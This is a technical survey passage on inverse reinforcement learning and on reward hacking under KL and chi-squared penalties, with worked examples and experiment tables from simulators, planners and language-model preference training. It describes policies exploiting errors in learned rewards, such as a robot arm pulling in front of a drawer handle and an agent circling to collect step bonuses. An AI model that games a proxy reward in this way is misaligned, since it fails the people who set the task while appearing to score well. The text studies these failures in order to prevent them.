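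Another option is to allow only rewards that depend only on the state, which rules out "turn left". Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) claim in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one expert is then enough if the matrix P − I has the highest rank it can, where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They also argue that large environments almost always meet this condition, because it holds with high probability when the transition probabilities are random.

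The rank condition isn't sufficient by itself. Suppose there are two states, and the agent moves to the first 75% of the time whatever it does. P − I then has the required rank of 1. But the expert's actions have no effect, so its behaviour is equally consistent with a reward for being in the second state and a penalty for being there. In an environment where actions do matter, these two rewards lead to opposite behaviour. The conclusion about random environments may still hold, since two actions with randomly drawn effects would almost never be interchangeable.

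### Experts in different environments

The expert turns left at the junction in one building and right in the other. Observing it in both buildings is enough to conclude that it is trying to reach the charger.

The general theory assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and that the expert maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus, which makes its actions somewhat random. Under these assumptions, the exact probabilities of the expert's actions in one environment determine the reward up to potential-based shaping for that environment's dynamics. A second environment with different dynamics allows a different set of shaping terms. If the two sets share only constants, the action probabilities from both environments determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough to find the optimal behaviour under any new dynamics.

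*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the exact condition is too weak when we see only a limited number of demonstrations, as we do in practice. In its example, the true reward is 1 for being in the second of two states, and one expert acts in each of two environments. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The condition holds, but the negative of the true reward explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in the second state. The best policy for the true reward stays about 66% of the time, while the best policy for its negative stays about 36% of the time.

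They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. If we picture all possible rewards as points on a plane, the rewards that nearly fit one expert form a narrow strip, and those that nearly fit the other form a second strip. When the strips cross at a wide angle, their overlap is small and the true reward is somewhere in it. When they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and contains very different rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss from using the learned reward in any new environment is at most

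constant × ε / sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the angle between the two environments' dynamics, and both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 91 times larger.

The constant can be very large. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, two of its factors alone multiply to about two trillion. So although the theorem shows that the loss goes to zero as ε does, it is little help in working out how many demonstrations are enough. Experiments on a small grid with wind support the claim that the angle matters. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learned reward worked better under a south wind when the experts' winds were stronger, which makes the angle larger.

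Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert works reasonably well under sufficiently similar dynamics. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because they limit the size of the rewards and measure the loss in absolute terms. STARC distance does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so it can be maximal even when the absolute loss is small.

### Choosing which environments to observe

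Demonstrations are hard to collect, and some environments are much more informative about the reward than others. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the expert next. The learner first goes through each available environment in turn to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

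After this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments provably shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term for any part of the reward that matters there but none of the available environments can reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this term. For example, if going left led to the charger in every building where we could watch the expert, we could not learn whether the expert wanted to reach the charger or to go left.

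In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations and 10 randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. They ran one version in which the training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree and another in which they differed unevenly.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly different | Worst loss × 100, unevenly different |
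|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Actively choosing the environment for each demonstration helps most when some environments are much more alike than others, because cycling through them then wastes demonstrations on environments that give similar information. A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new ones than copying the expert's actions, even though the usual reason to learn a reward is that it should transfer.

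In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows it has no preference among the places it can reach.

The version without a warm-up did at least as well in these tests as the version with one, but the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known. An extension allows for imperfect experts, but with extra error. All the experiments used small environments in which the researchers could compute the best policies exactly.

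## Counterexamples from rare, large reward errors under a KL penalty

Training a policy on a reward model changes the inputs that the reward model scores. Developers usually fit the reward model on comparisons of responses from the reference policy. Training the policy then makes highly scored responses more common, including some that were previously too rare to appear in those comparisons. A KL penalty limits this shift only on average, so the KL divergence can stay small even when one response becomes a billion times more likely.

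### One response that testing misses

Suppose the reference policy produces one worthless response with probability 10⁻¹². The reward model overrates this response by 10⁶ and scores every other response correctly. The mean squared error under the reference policy is 10⁻¹² × (10⁶)² = 1, so the root-mean-square error is also 1. A test on a million sampled responses would almost certainly find no error.

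Now take a policy that gives the worthless response a probability of 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02

The average proxy reward rises by 1,000, but the true reward does not rise. A KL penalty of weight β subtracts only 0.02β, so the change increases the penalised proxy objective unless β is above about 50,000.

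The penalized optimum is even worse, because it multiplies the worthless response's probability by exp(10⁶/β) before rescaling. At β = 0.05, the policy produces practically nothing else. Even at β = 36,000, it would produce the worthless response about half the time. With a penalty that strong, a reward difference of 1 between two ordinary responses changes their odds by about 0.003%, so the policy would learn almost nothing useful. The earlier ε²/(2β) bound doesn't help, because ε is the largest error on any response, which is 10⁶.

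### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. For example, a reward whose tail shrinks like 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, but a normally distributed reward is not. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as small as we like.

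We can construct one by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t. These rewards all exceed t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the reference policy's probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, log(1/P) grows in proportion to t, so the divergence levels off. The table shows this for c = 10.

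| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL divergence, tail 1/t³ | KL divergence, tail e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward is light-tailed, a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy can have only a slightly different average reward. So if the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies close to the reference have very large average proxy rewards but true rewards no better than the reference policy's. This holds regardless of how the errors relate to the true reward.

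The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. Strictly speaking, a language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still relevant when the largest rewards are as extreme relative to their rarity as those in the 10⁻¹² example.

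### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, and its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. That gain is very small for so much divergence, unlike in the 10⁻¹² example. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed a better one.

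Later evidence is consistent with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tails of reward scores closely matched a truncated normal distribution across prompts and models. But tails are difficult to measure. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether the result was stable across thresholds. Zhou's own measurements of a toxicity classifier's scores, on 30,000 responses per language model, first suggested very heavy tails. This was an artefact of the scores being probabilities, which can't exceed 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, the tails looked light.

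### Clipping the reward

Capping the learned reward is the simplest remedy for extreme scores. If ordinary responses earn between 0 and 1, a cap of 1 reduces the worthless response's error from 10⁶ to 1. At β = 0.05, the penalized optimum then gives that response a probability below 0.05%. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case.

The cap has to apply to each response's reward. If we cap the average instead, a policy can reach the cap by very occasionally producing a response with extremely high reward, which adds almost no KL divergence. Improving its other responses then earns no further reward.

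Clipping can also damage a correct reward. For example, a stock-trading agent's actual profits are heavy-tailed, and clipping would remove its incentive to care about the size of gains or losses beyond the clipping limit. This objection seems weaker for a chatbot, since no single answer is likely to be worth a million ordinary ones.

### Light tails without independence

Kwa and colleagues give a positive result for light-tailed errors. If the true reward V and the error X are light-tailed and independent under the reference policy, and V has no upper limit, then the true reward of the penalized optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero.

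The reason is that the optimum weights each response by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Under independence, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy earns the same true reward as if the reward model had no errors. (The tails must be light enough for an optimum to exist at every β, which rules out exponential ones.)

The formal statement of the theorem leaves out the requirement that the true reward V and the error be independent, although the paper's discussion lists it. The theorem is false without this requirement. For example, if V is normally distributed and the error is −2V, the proxy is −V, so training makes the true reward as low as possible.

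Errors that average zero at every level of true reward also don't guarantee that optimising the proxy will keep raising the true reward. In an example from the paper, the true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a larger spread than V when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Almost all responses with very high proxy scores then have V between −1 and 1, so selecting on the proxy cannot push the average true reward above 1. The paper says this average tends to 0 as the proxy score rises, but it tends to 1, because a response with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach the same score.

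Real reward models seem to violate independence in a similar way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested several highly ranked reward models on problems with checkable answers. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more.

Suppose we maximize a score under a KL penalty, and half of the reference policy's answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect answers.

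| Penalty weight β | Average score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 54% |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.24 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 7.91 | 2% |

Here the proxy keeps rising while the target falls, which is called *overoptimization*, even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true reward also explains the overoptimization measured in language models.

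The same thing happens in best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Whether or Where?* (2026) concludes that the best explanation for an extreme score is first the heaviest tail, then the largest spread, and only then a higher true reward.

### Why a chi-squared penalty bounds the damage

The *chi-squared divergence* uses squared probability ratios instead of their logarithms:

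χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²

Let e(y) be the learned reward minus the true reward. Moving from π₀ to π changes the average error by

Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1) · e(y)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a weighted sum of products like this is at most the square root of the weighted sum of the first factor's squares times the same quantity for the second factor. Therefore

gain from errors ≤ √χ² × (root-mean-square error under π₀)

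In the 10⁻¹² example, the policy makes the worthless response 10⁹ times as likely, so χ² is about 10⁻¹² × (10⁹)² = 10⁶. The bound is then 1,000 × 1, which equals the policy's gain. With the same root-mean-square error of 1, a policy with a χ² of 0.02 could gain at most 0.14 from errors, however they are distributed.

When training subtracts β·χ² from the reward, the optimal probability ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. At β = 0.05, the worthless response has a probability of about 0.00001 at the optimum, compared with nearly 1 under the KL penalty.

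We can also bound the loss in true reward. The trained policy's gain in proxy reward must be at least β·χ², because otherwise the reference policy would score higher on the penalized objective. At most √χ² · ε of that gain comes from errors, where ε is the root-mean-square error. The true reward therefore changes by at least β·χ² − √χ² · ε, which is never below −ε²/(4β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the trained policy is at most 0.05 worse than the reference. This bound resembles the one for KL penalties, but ε is now an average error instead of the largest one. The average is over everything the reference policy could produce, and a finite test can badly underestimate it.

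In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove related results for Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on such a divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, but it doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

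*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses this idea in a training method called chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which replaces log(π/π₀) in the DPO loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀) and clips the resulting reward differences. The method keeps the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, and DPO's formula for the reward in terms of the policy then fails. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy makes a response at most about 20 times as likely as it was under π₀. With a KL penalty, the factor can be almost 500 million.

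The guarantee depends on *coverage*, which is how well the reference policy π₀'s responses represent those of another policy π. The paper measures it with a coefficient, the average of π/π₀ over π's own responses, which equals 1 + χ² and is lower when coverage is better. A policy that always gives a response the reference policy produces half the time has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives a one-in-a-million response has a coefficient of a million. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO falls short of any given policy by at most an amount on the order of √(C/n), where C is that policy's coefficient. The bound also includes factors for the range of rewards and the size of the policy class. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

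An example from the paper has four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a useless filler otherwise. The safe response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and the other rare response and the filler are worth 0. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The reward model may then mix up the two, with these results:

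| Policy | Safe response | Worthless rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| DPO, β = 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.47 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

A larger β nearly rescues DPO here, but the paper also constructs a harder case in which no β does.

χPO's caution has a price. If the reward model had identified the good rare response correctly, DPO with β = 0.05 would have earned about 0.98, while χPO would still have earned about 0.50. The guarantee also shares two weaknesses with DPO's: the policy class must contain the penalized optimum, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on the coverage of a policy that nobody knows in advance. If people's preferences don't follow any reward function, the paper proves that no method can guarantee good results from good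 coverage of the best policy alone.

In a summarization experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO performed about equally well at standard settings, winning 56.5% and 55.8% of comparisons with a baseline. With β = 0.005 and four passes through the data, χPO still won 51.6%, but DPO won only 0.5%. χPO is therefore much less sensitive to poorly chosen settings. This is partly because its penalty includes both the KL and χ² divergences, so it is stronger than DPO's at the same β.

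### When a KL penalty is enough

A KL penalty does limit the damage when large errors are sufficiently rare. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality that holds for every λ > 0:

average |error| under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E₀ exp(λ·|error|)]

Here E₀ averages over the reference policy's responses. The exponential makes the last term enormous if extreme errors are not rare enough. But if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the signed version of this inequality limits the gain from errors to s·√(2·KL). With s = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.02, that limit is 0.2. The 10⁻¹² example has the same root-mean-square error and KL divergence but a gain of 1,000. If extreme errors are rare enough, a KL penalty protects against reward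 errors while still allowing the policy to favour rare, excellent responses.

Good coverage also removes much of the danger. If no available policy makes any response more than ten times as likely as the reference policy does, the average size of the errors can grow at most tenfold, however weak the KL penalty is.

Developers can also catch the error by collecting fresh data during training. Under the reference policy, it would take about a trillion samples to see the worthless response once. Once the policy's probability of producing it reaches 0.001, a batch of 10,000 responses contains it about ten times, and human ratings would expose the error. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove regret bounds for KL-penalized learning that collects data in this way. The learner observes a noisy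 reward for each response it produces and favours responses whose rewards are still uncertain. The bounds assume that true rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the best reward function in the learner's class is close to the truth for every response. They include a term for the remaining mismatch, and the learner must be given the size of that mismatch.

However, new human ratings are expensive, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* describes them as impractical in many settings. Developers can still update the reference policy without them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference policy during training worked better than gradually weakening the penalty. According to the paper, this is because a reset keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model worked well in the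 previous round, which weakening the penalty does not ensure.

### Limiting movement without repairing the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet object that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but "does not repair the proxy itself". A short calculation supports them. As β falls, the penalized optimum follows a path fixed by the reference policy and the learned reward. The true reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward under the current policy. In the example with correct and incorrect answers, both kinds have an average score of 1.33 at β = 3, so the covariance is zero and accuracy peaks.

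Choosing β therefore only determines where on the path to stop. If the covariance is negative at the start, even a small step lowers the true reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which policies exploited the model that scored them to a similar degree at every KL weight tried, from 0 to 0.1.

Wang and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method minimizes the worst-case regret over all rewards within a set distance of the learned one. In practice, this adds a bonus to the learned reward during training. On a half-billion-parameter model, the method raised the score from a separate reward model by up to 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. The comparison did not include training with an explicit KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether changing the reward works better than adding the penalty.

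This method does not repair every proxy either. For a single prompt and an unrestricted policy, the paper gives an exact solution that splits some probability among the responses with nearly the highest learned reward and assigns the rest to the top-scoring one. In the 10⁻¹² example, the top-scoring response is the worthless one, and if the other responses all have rewards near zero, the solution always chooses it unless the allowed distance is at least a million times the number of other responses.

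## Experiments in simulated environments with a known true reward

The theorem on heavy-tailed rewards proves that some policies have a high proxy reward and a poor true reward, but it does not prove that training produces such policies. Researchers can test this in a simulator, which can calculate both rewards for any policy at any stage of training. They can also train a second agent on the true reward, and if that agent does badly too, the proxy is not the only problem.

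### Random proxies in small environments

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, took the first as the true reward, and mixed in increasing amounts of the second to make 10 proxies. They increased the optimization by computing partly random policies and reducing the randomness step by step.

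In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the fully optimized policy earned less true reward than a less optimized one. This figure includes drops of any size and, as defined, cases in which the true reward falls from the start. The drops were less severe for short-sighted agents.

The explanation is geometric and can be shown with the triangle of policies for outcomes A, B and C. Suppose the true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 2, 3 and 0. Training starts from equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

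| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C runs out | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

At first, training mostly takes probability away from C, which improves both rewards. Once C's probability reaches zero, the only way to raise the proxy is to move probability from A to B, which lowers the true reward. In longer tasks, the possible visit counts form a many-sided solid, and the path training takes through it turns each time it meets a new face. Any turn can lead to a lower true reward. This becomes more likely later in training and is less likely when the two rewards are similar.

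Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards, which is a form of STARC distance. Training stops as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

where the distance is between visit counts. Until then, no true reward within the angle θ can have fallen. In the example, the angle is about 38 degrees and the right-hand side is 1.34. The first stretch gains 2.16 per unit of distance and the second only 0.71, so training stops when C runs out, with a true reward of 2.4. If the gains shrink along the path, as they do here, this is also the stopping point with the best worst case.

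The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops early enough to prevent a drop under every possible true reward within the angle. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, the rule would still have stopped at the same point, with a reward of 2.6 instead of 3. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but the guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets θ too low.

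### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues require less of a proxy. It only has to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Let r be this correlation, and measure each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy. For any policy that stays within situations the reference policy sometimes visits,

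true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proxy and true gains are both relative to the reference policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the trained and reference policies' visit counts. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a χ² of 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. A policy with a positive bound may not exist, but if training finds one, it has a higher true reward than the reference policy.

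This suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy during training. The usual KL penalty instead compares the two policies' action choices in each state, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action choices fail to give a bound like this in general. In their blood glucose simulator, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as the reference policy, so the penalty is small, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because there is only one step.

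They compared the penalties in the traffic simulator and three other environments. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost. In the glucose simulator, the policy doses insulin, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on it. In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

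| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on action choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on action choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
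| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty had disastrous results in every simulator. In the glucose simulator, the χ² penalty on visits closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward, while penalties on action choices closed none of it. In the pandemic simulator, the χ² penalty on visits closed only 11% of the gap. The choice of penalty mattered much less in the traffic simulator, where a χ² penalty on visited states alone did worse (−2.18) than any penalty on action choices. In the tomato grid, the penalized proxy beat training on the true reward, so the last row, which shows training on the true reward, isn't a strict upper limit.

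The researchers used the true reward to pick the best weight for each penalty, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do. These results therefore overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Any such reward is r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. With g for the proxy gain, the worst case is

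true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.125 to 0.14. The improvement comes from subtracting g², which is justified because the part of the policy's shift that follows the proxy cannot also cause harm through the remainder.

Over five runs per environment, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case rewards are unsurprising, since Liu and colleagues' method optimizes the worst case. A broader test in the traffic and pandemic simulators used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. Liu and colleagues' policies earned higher rewards on average, and more consistently, over a wide range of correlations.

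Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited some situations that the reference policy never did, where the bound gives no guarantee. The penalty there is infinite in theory, but in practice a neural network estimates it, and the original code updated that network too few times. More updates greatly reduced these visits.

### Planners that search against a learned reward

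Some robots optimize a proxy at run time by searching for actions that a reward model scores highly. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures how the true reward changes as this search optimizes the proxy more strongly. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, it generates 256 noisy versions of the policy's next 20 actions and scores them with a reward model trained on preference comparisons. It then averages these plans, weighting each by exp(score/λ), and carries out the first action of the result. Lowering λ strengthens the optimization by concentrating the weight on the top-scoring plans. The planner predicts outcomes with the simulator itself, so inaccurate physics predictions can't cause its failures.

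Two of the tasks use the simulated walkers HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers. In the others, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate. The table gives average true returns over at least 10 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
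| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Calibrated search, learned reward | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Hard search on the learned reward did worse than no search in all five environments. In four of them, hard search did well with the true reward, so errors in the learned reward must explain the failure. In the fifth, Hopper, it did badly even with the true reward, because the planner's 20-step horizon is too short to predict falls.

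The human labels for the drawer gave the worst result, although the reward model trained on them predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly. Hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs. In one recorded run, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it. Bakshi and Bose traced the problem to 55 pairs of clips that the labeller couldn't tell apart. When they ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the other 245 pairs, also ordered by true return, it never opened. Removing 55 random pairs instead still gave 6 successes in 10, so having less data was not the cause. A planner has to choose between similar plans, and the missing pairs showed how to rank close alternatives.

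Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model scores a planner's candidate plans. One drawer model had 88% accuracy, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return over those plans.

The calibrated search in the last row measures errors on those candidates instead. Bakshi and Bose prove that no weighting of the plans can guarantee an improvement if the errors vary at least as much as the learned scores do. If the errors vary less, weights based on a χ² penalty give the best worst-case result, and the penalty's strength depends on the size of the errors. To estimate that size, they ranked 100 pairs of candidate plans by true return.

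This was the safest method tested, but it still did worse than no search in four of the five columns. Its results also depended on who ranked the pairs. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the rankings came from the author whose labels had trained the reward model, compared with all 10 when they came from the other author.

Harder search sometimes helps. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to at least 375 with every number of labels tried. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search reached 948 on the drawer task but fell to 319 on the plate task. Choosing better pairs to label also helped. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from the planner's own behaviour, hard search scored 834 instead of 504.

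### Shaping bonuses, learning speed and final performance

The shaping theorem guarantees the right optimum, but not faster learning or a better policy after a limited training run. Hounwanou and colleagues make this distinction for their language-model potentials and claim only that the potentials preserve the optimum.

Even a perfect potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the true optimal values as its potential. The agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. As before, the best actions have a shaped reward of 0 with this potential, and the others have less. If the estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them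 all, possibly many times. If they start at −1, a poor action that the agent happens to try first can look better than the untried ones.

Adding the right constant to the potential of every state except the final ones corrects this mismatch. In a test with a reward only at the goal and five runs per setting, only agents with the right constant reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When each step instead gave a reward of −1, the right constant was about −20, and the runs either learned quickly or got stuck. Because the potential was zero wherever an episode stopped, hitting the time limit gave the agent a bonus of about 20, and some agents kept returning to the place where they had received it.

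In their later work on simulated robots, Müller and Kudenko found that the potentials from their small vision-language model sped up learning despite the model's labelling errors.

In the Montezuma's Revenge tests mentioned earlier, Forbes and colleagues compared policy-preserving methods with an ordinary bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They ran most methods 20 times.

- *Subtracting all the bonuses at the end of the episode* never earned any points in single runs of two versions. At a discount factor of 0.99, the scaling that offsets discounting makes a bonus from the first of 1,000 steps come back about 23,000 times larger.
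- *Subtracting each bonus one step later* avoids this explosion but did significantly worse than the ordinary bonus in 10 runs.
- *Fading the bonus to zero* by the middle of training gave good early results, but performance dropped sharply as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.
- *Correcting only the bonuses that would change the best action* did better than the ordinary bonus when the researchers phased the correction in gradually. The p-value was 0.038, which is modest evidence because they tried three variants.

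With the fading bonus, the agent learned quickly at first but ended with a poor result, even though by then it was training on exactly the right objective.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward bonuses as program code. These bonuses are not potential-based, so nothing guarantees that they preserve the best policy. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One bonus gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, completing the task only about 5% of the time.

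The researchers also let the model revise its code up to three times after short training runs and gave it a list of common mistakes to avoid. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over 10 runs.

| Task | No bonus | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8-by-8 grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
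| Gap in a lava wall | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

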